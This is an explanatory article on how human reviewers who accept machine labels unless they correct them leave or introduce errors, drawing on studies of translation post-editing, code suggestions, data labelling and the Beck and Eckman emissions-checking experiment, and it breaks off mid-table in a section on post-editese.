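# Default acceptance of machine labels and the drift of human correction standards

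## What does it mean for a machine's label to stand unless someone corrects it?

Default acceptance of machine labels is the practice of treating a model's output as final unless a person changes it. Translators, programmers and people who prepare data for machine learning sometimes work this way, mostly because checking a draft seems to take less work than producing one. The practice raises questions about which errors people correct, which they leave, and whether their own idea of an error shifts after they have spent enough time with the machine's proposals.

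*Post-Editing Instructions* (2009), a guide for people who correct machine translation, contains a simple example. The machine translated "The exact protocol depends on your hardware" as "Le moment exact protocole dépend de votre matériel", which is not grammatical French. The editor changed this to "Le protocole précis dépend de votre matériel." Under the guide's rules, the editor had to remove the stray "moment" but had no reason to replace "exact" with "précis", because "exact" was already correct. The words the editor did not touch went into the final text as the machine wrote them.

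A code editor shows the proposal as grey text. In GitHub's example, a programmer types "class Test" in a Java file, the Copilot assistant suggests a class body, and pressing Tab accepts it. According to Visual Studio Code's *Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code*, the programmer can also accept part of the suggestion or keep typing, so doing nothing amounts to a refusal. After the programmer presses Tab, the default reverses, and the code stays in the file until somebody changes it.

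The simplest example comes from data labelling. The image-labelling tool in *Beyond Active Learning* (2023) shows a picture with a suggested category, which the user can replace by picking or typing another. Pressing "Next Image" makes the current category final, whether or not the user has thought about it.

### The terms

All three are forms of an *accept-unless-corrected workflow*, in which the machine label becomes final unless a person changes it. A *machine label* is any output that a model proposes for human review, such as a category, an error mark, a translation, a code change or a preference between two answers. Translators call their version *post-editing*, which means correcting machine translation instead of translating from scratch. In data labelling the usual name is *pre-annotation*, meaning that a machine fills in labels before a human annotator sees the item. A *blind label*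 comes from a person who has not seen the machine's proposal.

A reviewer's *correction standard* is what they believe the right output is, and so what they count as an error. Their *correction threshold* is how sure they must be of an error, or how far the output must be from the standard, before they change it. The translation guide mostly affects the threshold. It tells editors to make as few edits as possible, and to leave a passage alone if no improvement comes to mind at once. The international standard for post-editing, ISO 18587, both encourages and discourages changes. According to *Re-thinking Machine Translation Post-Editing Guidelines*, it asks editors to produce text indistinguishable from human translation while keeping as much of the machine's output as possible. An editor could meet both requirements and still deliver sentences they would not have written themselves.

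The *undercorrection* rate is the share of wrong machine labels that reviewers leave in place, and the *overcorrection* rate is the share of right ones that they change. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured both by asking 2,784 people to check greenhouse-gas figures against tables from company reports. Participants typically saw a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI" and judged whether it was correct. (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions along a company's value chain.) The researchers wrote the proposed figures themselves, so they controlled every error, and they already had expert answers to score against. A team labelling new data has no such answers, so it cannot compute either rate.

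In psychology, *anchoring* is the tendency for a judgement to shift towards a value seen beforehand, and *automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion without checking it enough. The two overlap, though anchoring can affect even a reviewer who checks everything carefully.

In AI development, an *alignment target* is the set of human judgements, edits or written rules that a model is trained to match. If people produce those judgements by reviewing machine labels, the next model also learns the errors they leave uncorrected.

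The workflow is older than this vocabulary. Statistical offices turn written census answers into numeric codes, and for a long time they checked the coding by showing a second clerk the first clerk's code, which stood unless the second clerk changed it. Lyberg (1986) calls this dependent verification in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*. The office's rule of thumb was that half of the wrong codes would go uncorrected. In one sample from the 1965 Swedish census, verification cut errors by 53% for an easy variable, a person's relationship to the head of the household, but by only 34% for industry, which needed a three-digit code. Lyberg thought such figures were probably somewhat unfair to the verifiers, since the "true" code was usually a majority vote among three skilled coders who sometimes disagreed.

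Both clerks were human, so undercorrection can happen without a machine. Lyberg attributed it to the verifier seeing the first code. Some of it must come from hard items, where the second clerk would have made the same mistake alone. By 1986 Statistics Sweden had more or less switched to independent verification, in which each coder works without seeing the others' codes. Lyberg considered it more reliable but slower and more expensive.

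### What an unchanged label can mean

A reviewer who leaves a machine label unchanged may have worked out an answer and agreed with the label, judged it below their standard but good enough to leave, looked but missed an error, or not looked at all. In all four cases, the record shows the model's label with a final status.

An uncorrected label doesn't show whether the reviewer agreed with it or just let it stand, because the workflow never asks for a separate answer. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, point out that people who only confirm or modify a system's assessment never state a judgement of their own. Their example is RisCanvi, which estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials disagree with it 3.2% of the time, although fewer than two in ten of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend.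 Officials could disagree this rarely because they study each file and reach the same conclusion, or because they confirm the assessment without studying the file.

There is evidence that people accept labels without judging them. *Reading Between the Lines* (2022) classified what programmers were doing while a Copilot suggestion was on the screen. They accepted about 34% of suggestions on average, but 98% when they were putting off thinking about the code. In those cases they wanted to see the code with highlighting or find out where it led, so their acceptance indicated almost nothing about its quality.

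Other reviewers look and still miss errors. In the emissions experiment, people caught 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or scope, so many of them were evidently reading the tables. But they caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the definitions, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. The stored label doesn't show whether someone who misapplied a rule "missed" the error or sincerely "agreed" with the machine, and the answer partly depends on how those words are defined.

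Even when reviewers edit a machine's output, they may miss its errors. The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained errors. The doctors missed two thirds of these on average, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Epocrates, summarising the same study, reports that the doctors submitted only 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, so some doctors changed a faulty draft but left the error in it. A team that counts every edited item as checked would therefore overestimate how well its items were checked.

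Timing individual items does not help much either. Beck and colleagues found that people spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong proposals and 55 on right ones, and the average was the same whether or not they judged the proposal correctly.

When annotators label an item before seeing the machine's label, they provide a second answer to compare with it. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual text-labelling project, shows annotators the model's labels only after they have made their first judgement. This can take longer. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) describes a small trial in which two annotators marked sentiment and emotion in text fragments. When the model's labels were hidden, agreement was only slightly lower but the work took about 50% longer, so the team went back to showing the labels for the next 160 fragments. That was a sensible way to save time if the visible labels were not influencing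 the annotators, but agreement figures alone cannot establish this.

Pre-filled labels do not always save time. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) found that crowdworkers who saw model suggestions were no faster than those who worked alone. Those working alone averaged 54 seconds per item, while those given pre-highlighted labels averaged 66 seconds, though the second group also had to rate the suggestions.

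### A worked example

Suppose a model labels 1,000 items and gets 900 right. Reviewers correctly fix 70% of the errors but also wrongly change 2% of the right labels.

| | Reviewers leave it | Reviewers change it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model was right | 882 (right) | 18 (now wrong) | 900 |
| Model was wrong | 30 (still wrong) | 70 (now right) | 100 |
| Total | 912 | 88 | 1,000 |

The final set is 95.2% accurate. Of its 48 errors, 30 remained from the model's labels and people added 18. The review helped because it removed more than half of the errors.

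If the team scores the model against this reviewed set as if it were the truth, the model matches 912 items and gets 91.2%, although its true accuracy is 90%. The 30 errors that nobody caught count as successes. The errors that remain in the set favour the model, since 30 of the 48 repeat its answer. A rival model that labelled those 30 items correctly would lose points on them.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the general formula. Write θ for the model's true accuracy, s for the share of its right answers that people mark as right, and α for the share of its wrong answers that people mark as right. The measured accuracy r is then

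r = sθ + α(1 − θ).

Here α is the undercorrection rate and 1 − s is the overcorrection rate. With s = 0.98, α = 0.30 and θ = 0.90, r = 0.882 + 0.030 = 0.912. The bias, r − θ, equals α(1 − θ) − (1 − s)θ, which is the errors people left minus the errors they added. Anyone who knows both rates can recover the true 90% from θ = (r − α)/(s − α). But a log of accepted labels does not contain the rates, so someone has to estimate them separately.

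The measured score can also be too low. If the two rates stayed the same, a model with a true accuracy above 93.75% would score below its true accuracy, because reviewers would spoil more correct labels than they missed errors. Above about 97.2%, the review would make the data worse. Reviewers' rates would probably change as the model improved, but a workflow that helps with a mediocre model may not help with a very good one.

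An inflation of 1.2 points is small, and real cases can be far worse. Schroeder and colleagues had GPT-4 assign themes to 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about health and vaccines. They scored its labels with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that were right with the share of the right labels that it found. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the majority labels of annotators who worked alone. The same output averaged 0.79 against the majority labels of annotators who had seen its suggestions. These themes are matters of interpretation, so the unassisted majority is not the truth in the way that the 90% is in the example, but the score rose only because the annotators' labels were different.

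### Three meanings of drift

If a team's reviewers correct fewer labels than they did six months ago, the model may have improved. If it has not, people will say that the reviewers have "drifted", which can mean that they check less, that seeing the machine's label biases their judgements towards it, or that their correction standard has changed permanently. The evidence is strongest for bias towards the displayed label and much weaker for a lasting change in standards, so findings about one should not be treated as findings about another.

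Reviewers who check less may still hold their original standard but look less often, or want to be surer before they act. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024) calls this "gradual overreliance", a habit that forms as unproblematic examples repeat. Beck and colleagues looked for something similar by making the first three proposals all correct for some participants and all incorrect for others. This made no real difference to how participants handled the next seven. But ten screens is a short task, so the result is weak evidence about someone who has reviewed the same system's output for months.

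A label on the screen can influence people's judgments right away. In the first of two experiments by Agudo and colleagues, 150 people judged defendants' guilt from witness statements. In the case where the AI's assessment was wrong, 66.2% of those who judged before seeing it were correct, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen it. The assessment also influenced people in the two cases where the AI was right, with 63.2% of those who saw it first getting both cases right, compared with 35.1% of those who judged first.

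The pull of a machine's labels can also make reviewers stricter. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, raters who started from machine-made error marks ended up with about three times as many marks as raters who started from nothing, and gave the translations lower scores. Some of the extra marks may identify real errors that unaided raters missed.

If machine labels change a person's standard, the change should persist after the labels are removed. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested for this with a made-up medical task. Participants classified 60 tissue samples with help from a biased AI and then 25 more alone. People can carry the AI's errors into the unassisted part, and a warning reduced this. The task had an explicit rule about which colour of cell predominated, so it is hard to say whether participants came to see the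 samples differently or had picked up a habit of answering.

People's grading standards can also change when there is no machine label to copy. The University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes "criteria drift", a term Shankar and colleagues introduced in 2024 for the way people refine their criteria as they grade, partly in response to the particular outputs they see. Some of this drift is surely learning, since a reviewer who has read 500 answers may have a better idea of what a good one looks like than a reviewer who has read five.

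## Why do reviewers leave errors they could fix?

It is sometimes reasonable for a reviewer to leave a label they suspect is wrong, because changing it takes some effort and the suspicion may be mistaken. A simple decision rule gives the point at which correcting becomes worthwhile and shows how screen design can move that point.

Let p be the reviewer's probability that the label is wrong, B the value of fixing a wrong label, H the harm of changing a right one, and c the effort of making the correction, all in the same units. Correcting gains B with probability p, loses H with probability 1 − p, and costs c either way. The reviewer should therefore correct when

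pB − (1 − p)H − c > 0,

which rearranges to

p > (c + H)/(B + H).

The right-hand side is the correction threshold. Suppose B = 1 and H = 0.5. If a correction takes one click, so that c = 0.1, the threshold is 0.40. If the reviewer has to look up the right value and type it in, c might be 0.4, and the threshold rises to 0.60. A reviewer who thinks a label has a 50% chance of being wrong would change it in the first case and leave it in the second.

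The rule can predict behaviour only if B and c are the reviewer's own values. Each correction takes time from a crowdworker on a fixed fee, who may gain almost nothing from a better dataset. If c is larger than B, the threshold is above 1 and the reviewer should never correct anything under the rule, even though the team that ordered the labels would want most of the errors fixed. Most people are more conscientious than that, but their interests still differ from the team's.

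Noticing an error can also be easier than knowing the right answer. Suppose the reviewer finds the right replacement only a fraction q of the time, and swapping one wrong label for another does no extra harm. The threshold becomes (c + H)/(qB + H), which is 0.60 when c = 0.1 and q = 0.5, as high as in the typing example. A reviewer can be fairly sure that a translated sentence is wrong and still leave it because they can't think of a better one.

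### Missing an error and choosing to leave it

A reviewer who sees nothing suspicious has a low p and will leave the label whatever the threshold is. *Signal detection theory*, a standard tool in psychology, distinguishes this reviewer from one who has doubts but doesn't act on them.

The theory assumes that every label arouses some amount of suspicion. Wrong labels arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap, because some right labels look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is the reviewer's *sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"). The reviewer changes every label that arouses more than a certain amount of suspicion. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, then

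d′ = z(share of wrong labels changed) − z(share of right labels changed),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve. The first row below uses the rates from the earlier example of 1,000 labels.

| Reviewer | Wrong labels changed | Right labels changed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 2% | 2.6 |
| Same sensitivity, higher threshold | 50% | 0.5% | 2.6 |
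| Lower sensitivity | 50% | 2% | 2.1 |

The last two reviewers both leave half of the errors in place, so a team that knew only the undercorrection rate could not tell them apart. The cautious reviewer could return to catching 70% of the errors by changing 2% of the correct labels, while the less sensitive reviewer would have to change about 6% to catch as many.

### The emissions experiment

The emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues tested several explanations of undercorrection at once, drawing on survey research on dependent verification, in which the second coder sees the first coder's answer. *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* (Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues, 2012) reports experiments in which second coders missed at least half of the errors. People who checked lists of homes for a survey did better, but still added only 81% of the missing homes.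 The paper offers four explanations: people try to save mental effort, rely on rules of thumb, are swayed by how they feel about the source, and expect a system's output to follow some logic.

Each of the 2,784 participants checked ten tables, starting with the same three. The researchers randomly varied three things, which gave eight groups. Some participants had to type the correct figure whenever they rejected the proposed one, while others only had to mark it as incorrect. Depending on the group, the first three proposals were either all correct or all incorrect. Half of the participants could earn a bonus for accuracy. The scores cover only the last seven tables, in which four proposals were incorrect and three were correct.

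Having to type a replacement made participants correct less. They accepted more wrong figures and rejected fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. This difference was statistically significant in the raw comparison but disappeared in a regression that controlled for demographics, attitudes to AI and time spent. There is no good evidence that the extra work made participants less accurate overall.

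In the journal version, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) emphasise that the typing requirement led people to accept more wrong figures (undercorrection), but the evidence that it reduced overcorrection is stronger. An earlier analysis of the same data, in Beck's *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), found a clear drop in overcorrection and a rise in undercorrection that was too small to distinguish from zero. Converting the coefficients to percentages for the analysis's baseline group gives a fall in overcorrection from about 37% to 32% and a rise in undercorrection from about 32% to 34%. That group consists of young Asian American women who worked fast, were relatively sceptical of AI, had no bonus on offer and saw no early errors.

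Those rates give a d′ of 0.80 without the typing and 0.88 with it. Sensitivity hardly changed, but the threshold rose, as the decision rule predicts when c increases. The calculation is rough because it averages over tables of very different difficulty.

Effort may not be the whole explanation. A participant who has to type the right figure must go back to the table to find it, and may then discover that the machine was right. Beck mentions that people spent longer on the task when they had to supply corrections, which fits this reading. The requirement may have prevented some bad corrections as well as discouraging some good ones.

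The effect on accuracy would depend on how often the machine is wrong. If one proposal in ten had been wrong, the same changes in the baseline group's rates would have raised accuracy by between four and five points, because there would have been more correct figures to protect. But more of the remaining errors would have been the machine's own, which matters if the labels are later used to train or test a model.

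A bonus should lower the threshold, because it makes accuracy worth more relative to effort. Doubling both B and H in the typing example lowers the threshold from 0.60 to 0.47. In the experiment the bonus made no clear difference, but it was small. The most accurate tenth of participants received £0.75 on top of a £1.95 fee, so the bonus was worth about 7.5 pence to the average person. Beck and colleagues also suggest that people may already have been trying as hard as they could. In the earlier analysis, participants with both the bonus and the typing requirement made even fewer corrections, which Beck found hard to interpret.

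Three wrong proposals at the start should have raised p for anyone who noticed them, but they made no clear difference either. Participants may not have noticed the errors, or they may have checked each table without relying on the earlier ones.

Much of the undercorrection probably occurred because participants had trouble telling wrong proposals from right ones. They caught far fewer errors that depended on the annotation rules than spelling errors, although both took about the same amount of typing to correct. A table from BlackBerry led to overcorrection instead. The proposed figure was right, but only 21% of participants handled it correctly, because they needed to know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Only three of the seven scored proposals were right, so this table probably accounts for a good part of the overcorrection.

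The researchers surveyed 1,230 of the participants about AI a week before the task, and those with favourable views accepted more wrong figures. In the earlier analysis, undercorrection in the baseline group was about 32% among people below the median in their liking for AI and about 39% among those at or above it. Overcorrection was slightly lower in the second group, at about 35% compared with 37%, so part of the difference looks like a higher threshold for making corrections. The study did not assign attitudes at random, and people who like AI may differ from sceptics in other ways that affect how they check a table.

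Total time had almost no correlation with accuracy, but in the regression, the fastest quarter of participants did clearly worse than everyone else. For the baseline group, the estimated undercorrection rate is 32% among the fastest quarter and between 19% and 21% in each of the three slower quarters. A moderate amount of time seems to be enough, since the slowest participants did no better than those in the middle. Again, people chose their own pace, so carefulness may explain both the time and the accuracy.

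### Defaults, anchors and trust in the machine

People often keep a default even when changing it would take one click. Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed. When they were donors unless they opted out, 82% stayed donors, and when they had to choose without a default, 79% agreed. People may take a default as advice, or they may not want to be responsible for departing from it.

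The emissions experiment did not test acceptance by default, because participants had to answer "Correct" or "Incorrect" for every figure. In the image-labelling tool with the "Next Image" button, a person can accept the label without answering. Undercorrection could well be higher there, but the experiment does not provide an estimate of how much.

Anchoring affects the reviewer's opinion of the right answer. In the classic demonstration, from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), participants watched a wheel of fortune spin and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. A reviewer anchored on the machine's label has a lower p, because the label looks closer to what they now think is right.

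Unlike the wheel, a machine label usually carries information. If a model is right 90% of the time, a reviewer who moves towards its answer is often right to do so. To find out whether people move too far, researchers need a group that judges without seeing the label. Agudo and colleagues came close to this in their experiment on defendants' guilt, where some people gave their own judgement before seeing the machine's. Beck and colleagues regret not having an unassisted group, and without one their results are consistent with anchoring but don't establish it.

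In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a much easier task. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the five answers were correct. Either four answers were correct, making the fair mark 8, or only one was, making it 2. The teachers could work out the fair mark by counting, but their own marks were on average between 1.4 and 1.9 points away from it. Leaving the proposed mark unchanged would have put them 3 points away.

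Many teachers seem to have corrected the mark only partway. Goulas and colleagues describe this as strong anchoring. They may be right, but no group marked the exercise without seeing a proposed mark, and some teachers may have thought that effort or a partly right answer deserved credit.

Automation bias depends on who or what made the suggestion. In an early study, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave people a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid missed events it failed to flag, and sometimes followed its advice when fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

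The teachers' experiment showed reviewers the same error under two descriptions, attributing the mark of 5 to a colleague in half of the cases and to an algorithm in the other half. When the mark was too low, teachers deferred more to the algorithm. Those who thought an algorithm had given the mark ended up about 1.6 points from the fair mark, compared with 1.4 for those who thought a colleague had given it. The gap was 0.3 points after adjustment for the teachers' characteristics. When the mark was too high, the source made no clear difference.

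Goulas and colleagues attribute this mainly to teachers seeing a harsh algorithm as competent. That explanation is shaky, because teachers rated the algorithm as less able than the human colleague whether its mark was harsh or lenient, and they gave those ratings after they had finished marking. The extra deference was clearest among teachers who were under 51 or rated their own technological skills highly, though the differences between groups were uncertain. Crowdworkers who viewed AI favourably showed a similar pattern. The emissions experiment attributed every figure to the AI, so the link with attitudes suggests automation bias but doesn't establish that people would have checked a human's figures more carefully.

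### When errors are rare

Reviewers may also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search for targets in images somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. Fleck and Mitroff report in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that participants in that study missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

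Even a reviewer who applies the decision rule perfectly will leave a larger share of the errors made by a better model. When errors are rare, any given label is probably right, so the reviewer needs stronger evidence to reach the same p. At the one-click threshold of 0.40, the evidence has to favour an error by 6 to 1 before a correction is worthwhile if 10% of labels are wrong, and by 66 to 1 if 1% are wrong.

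Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found roughly this behaviour. As the share of images with targets varied, people's sensitivity stayed the same, but their decision threshold and the point at which they gave up looking both changed. The decision rule does not cover giving up early, which is a separate problem. A reviewer who stops reading a long answer after the first paragraph never sees the evidence in the second.

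Fleck and Mitroff suspected that many of the misses were slips. They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among other objects on 1,400 screens. Half of the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Without the key, people missed 10% of the tools when half of the screens contained one and 31% when only 2% did. With the key, they missed 4% and 10%, and the effect of rarity was no longer statistically significant. People had often seen the tool but had already pressed "absent" out of habit.

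The average answer took less than three seconds, so this explanation suits fast work. A programmer who accepts code with a keystroke, or an annotator who clicks through simple images, might make the same kind of slip. The explanation seems less relevant to the emissions tables, where people spent nearly a minute on each screen.

Evidence from radiology, where readers also take their time, is mixed. Fleck and Mitroff cite a 2003 laboratory study by Gur and colleagues in which the rarity of disease did not significantly affect accuracy. A later study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found a large effect. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, an article about that study, readers missed 30% of the cancers in a clinical setting but 12% of the same cancers when cancer was common among the images.

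In the emissions experiment, four of the seven scored proposals were wrong for every participant, so suspicion was usually justified and the effect of rare errors was not tested. Someone who checks a model that errs once in a hundred labels may well leave a larger share of its errors uncorrected, so an undercorrection rate measured on a weaker model may not apply to a more accurate one.

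## What do translators leave unchanged when they edit machine translation?

Translators may leave a clumsy phrase in a machine translation because they are following the client's instructions. The client decides in advance how good the text must be, and that decision largely determines how bad a phrase has to be before the translator changes it.

### Light and full post-editing

*Light post-editing* makes a text accurate and understandable with as few changes as possible, and suits material not meant for publication. *Full post-editing* aims for the quality of a human translation. *Re-thinking Machine Translation Post-Editing Guidelines* traces the distinction to a 2003 proposal by Allen, made when companies mostly used machine translation for large volumes of technical documents.

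The translation company Semantix tells its editors in *How to work with light post-editing* to use as much of the raw output as possible, check that nothing is missing or added, and ignore style and inconsistent terminology. Semantix pays by the word and expects editors to work about twice as fast as they would translate. Under the decision rule, the client has set the value of fixing a fault of style at roughly zero, while the fix still takes the editor unpaid time.

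Full post-editing leaves more room for disagreement about what to change. ISO 18587, the standard that both encourages and discourages changes, covers only this level (ISO, 2017). Hu and Cadwell report that the industry association TAUS published its own guidelines in 2010 as a baseline for organisations to adapt. According to O'Brien (2022), TAUS treats changes of style as part of full post-editing. But *Iterative Translation Refinement with Large Language Models* (2023) notes that the people who produce post-editing data usually have instructions not to improve style. O'Brien also asks what counts as an "essential" fix, since organisations may define it differently. Translators have trouble separating essential changes from preferences, and many do full post-editing whichever level the client ordered.

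ISO is revising the standard. DIN (2026), Germany's standards body, published the draft in September and took comments until 11 November. The draft's title refers to "non-human translation output" instead of machine translation. The trade association ATC wrote of an earlier draft that its structure now matches the standard for ordinary translation, because the process and the quality should be similar either way. If clients come to expect that, the threshold for full post-editing ought to fall.

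### How much do editors change?

The usual measure is the *human-targeted translation edit rate*, or HTER. It compares the machine's text with the edited one:

HTER = (insertions + deletions + substitutions + moves) / number of words in the edited text.

*DivEMT* (Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues, 2022) includes the English sentence "Inland waterways can be a good theme to base a holiday around." The machine's Dutch version ended "om een vakantie rond te zetten", roughly "to put a holiday around". The editor replaced "zetten" with "organiseren" (organise) and left the other eleven words alone, so HTER is 1/12, or 8.3%. Another translator, who worked from scratch, ended the sentence with "voor een vakantie" ("for a holiday"). The edited version keeps the English construction, which the HTER score does not reflect.

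A low HTER can mean that the machine translated well or that the editor left many errors uncorrected. When NIST, the US standards agency, scored machine translation by edit distance for the BOLT research programme, it wanted the fewest edits that would make the output as meaningful and understandable as a carefully checked human translation. In everyday work nobody defines the goal so precisely, and the rate depends on the editor's habits as well as the quality of the machine's output.

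In the *DivEMT* study, 18 professional translators, three for each of six languages, had to produce text of publishable quality. When they edited Google Translate output, they left about 25% of sentences unchanged in Dutch and Italian but only about 3% in Ukrainian and Vietnamese. Much of this difference presumably comes from the quality of the machine translation, but translators of the same language also differed. *DivEMT* labels the unchanged sentences "error-less" but did not assess the final texts, so some of those sentences may well have contained errors.

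Post-editing was faster than translating from scratch in all six languages. With Google Translate, the median speed gain ranged from 32% for Vietnamese to 119% for Dutch. An older open model, mBART-50, gave smaller gains, down to 10% for Arabic. Four of the 18 translators still felt post-editing had slowed them down. *DivEMT* links such impressions to particularly bad machine-translated sentences, which seem to shape translators' opinions more than the average sentence does.

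Editors leave most human translation alone too, so a high share of untouched sentences does not by itself mean that they defer to the machine. Fischer and Läubli (2020), in *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?*, tested this at an insurance company. They gave ten in-house translators documents in which half of the segments came from a machine and half from a professional translator. They told the translators that all of it was machine translation and asked them to correct spelling and grammar but not style.

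| Translation from German into | Human segments changed | Machine segments changed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 13% | 25% |
| French | 28% | 38% |
| Italian | 27% | 20% |

The differences for English and French were statistically significant, but the opposite difference for Italian was not. So the machine's text needed somewhat more work in two of the three languages, but the translators left most segments unchanged, whether a machine or a person had translated them. Some of the changes to human segments were needed, because they fixed wrong terms or inconsistencies caused by mixing the two translations in one document.

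### Which errors survive?

Edit rates can't show whether editors changed the right things. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested this by planting 13 critical errors in machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts. They then had 24 professionals edit the texts in Italian or Dutch. Six worked without help, and the other 18, in three groups of six, saw possible errors highlighted.

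The unaided editors caught 44% of the planted errors. All the editors dealt with some added text, and 83% fixed a video game title that should have stayed in English. Only half restored a missing "no" in a medical abstract, an omission that changed a finding of no significant differences into a finding of significant differences. Only 17% noticed a pair of swapped numbers, and nobody corrected any of three wrong acronyms in one document. Several commonly missed errors read well in the translation, so an editor could find them only by comparing the sentence closely with the English. Thirteen errors and six editors are too few to rank the error types with confidence.

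Highlighting raised the share of planted errors that editors caught to between 60% and 63%. One of the three highlighting methods, which used the translation model's own uncertainty, marked every planted error in both languages, yet the editors who saw its highlights left 40% of those errors uncorrected. False alarms were probably part of the reason, since several translators complained that the highlights often weren't mistakes. Highlighting did not help editors catch the missing "no", which between 33% and 50% of those in the highlighted groups restored.

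Highlights also affected how much translators edited overall. Italian translators who saw them changed more than twice as much text as those who did not, while Dutch translators who saw them changed about a third less. Most said afterwards that the highlights had not influenced them.

Sarti and colleagues also had other translators mark ordinary errors in 148 sampled segments, before and after editing. The average counts for the editors without highlights were as follows.

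| Language | Major errors before | Major errors after | Minor errors before | Minor errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 55 | 19 | 95 | 79 |
| Dutch | 39 | 24 | 95 | 77 |

Major errors fell by 65% in Italian and 38% in Dutch, but minor errors fell by less than 20% in both. One would expect this pattern if editors had learned to fix important errors and leave the rest. The counts after editing include problems that editors introduced or only partly fixed. In Italian, for example, major readability problems fell from 17 to 5 while minor ones rose from 25 to 30. But tolerating small faults does not justify leaving the planted errors, because any guideline would have required editors to fix a reversed medical finding.

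### Knowledge and caution

Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, compared how two groups edited the same abstracts of language technology research, which DeepL, Systran and eTranslation had translated from English into French. One group was 16 researchers in the field. The other was four people with a background in translation or linguistics, whom Minder et al. call translators. Both groups had to make the text acceptable for a French journal and were not told to preserve the machine's wording. The study classified what each group did with 24 of the abstracts.

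| What the editors did | Researchers | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected an error | 255 | 194 |
| Changed an error but left it wrong | 30 | 33 |
| Left an error unchanged | 68 | 131 |
| Replaced correct text with other correct text | 99 | 49 |
| Turned correct text into an error | 33 | 26 |

By these counts, the undercorrection rate was 19% for the researchers and 37% for the translators. If failed corrections are included, 28% and 46% of the machine's errors remained in some form.

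Minder and colleagues suggest two reasons why the translators changed less. They may have followed the profession's habit of making only necessary changes, which would mean a higher threshold for editing, or they may have lacked the knowledge to recognise the errors, which would mean a lower sensitivity to them. Caution alone does not explain the counts very well. The translators failed in 15% of their attempts to fix an error, compared with 11% for the researchers, and when they changed correct text they damaged it 35% of the time, compared with 25%. This suggests that they lacked subject knowledge, though the counts are small. The researchers also had an unusual advantage, because the study encouraged them to edit their own publications and they knew what the text was supposed to mean.

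The table also shows that about a third of the researchers' changes and a quarter of the translators' changes were to text that was already correct. Most of these changes did no harm, and some may have improved the style. But the researchers introduced 33 errors, a quarter of the 131 in their final texts. Calculating an overcorrection rate would require counting all the correct passages that editors could have changed, which is hard to define for running text.

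The quality of the machine translation affected the translators' edited texts more than the researchers'. The study scored each text out of 100, subtracting points for errors according to their severity. The raw translations averaged 62, the translators' versions 78 and the researchers' versions 87. eTranslation's output was clearly the worst, and the translators' versions of it also scored fairly low, but the researchers' versions did not. Across the full set of 337 edited abstracts, the researchers' HTER rose from 13.8% on DeepL's output to 24.4% on eTranslation's. The translators' HTER rose only from 7.1% to 10.6%, so they did little extra editing when the machine translation was worse.

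Better machine output did not always lead to a better final text. DeepL produced the best raw translations, but the edited versions of Systran's output scored higher, at 90 compared with 85. With only 24 abstracts, this difference may be due to chance. Systran's mistakes may also have been easier to see, because relatively few were errors of meaning and more were errors of language and terminology.

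### Post-editese

Editors can also leave behind something that no error count would detect. Translations in general tend to be simpler and more standardised than texts written directly in the language, and to keep traces of the original. Researchers call this "translationese". Toral (2019), in *Post-editese*, asked whether post-edited translations have these traits more strongly than human translations from scratch. Toral compared the two in three existing datasets covering five translation directions, from German, Spanish and Chinese as well as English, using four measures:

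- *Word variety* is the number of different words divided by the total number of words.
- *Lexical density* is the share of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs among all words.
- The *length ratio* is the difference in length between the translation and the original, divided by the length of the original. A free translation tends to have a larger one.
- *Word-class order* compares a translation's sequences of nouns, verbs and so on with sequences typical of the source and target languages. A lower score means that the translation is closer to the source language.

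The table gives the range of results for post-edited text relative to human translation. The Taraxü dataset has its own column because its human translators worked from Czech originals, not from the German, English or Spanish texts that the machines translated.

| Measure | Taraxü (news) | Other two datasets (subtitles and news) |
|---|---|---|
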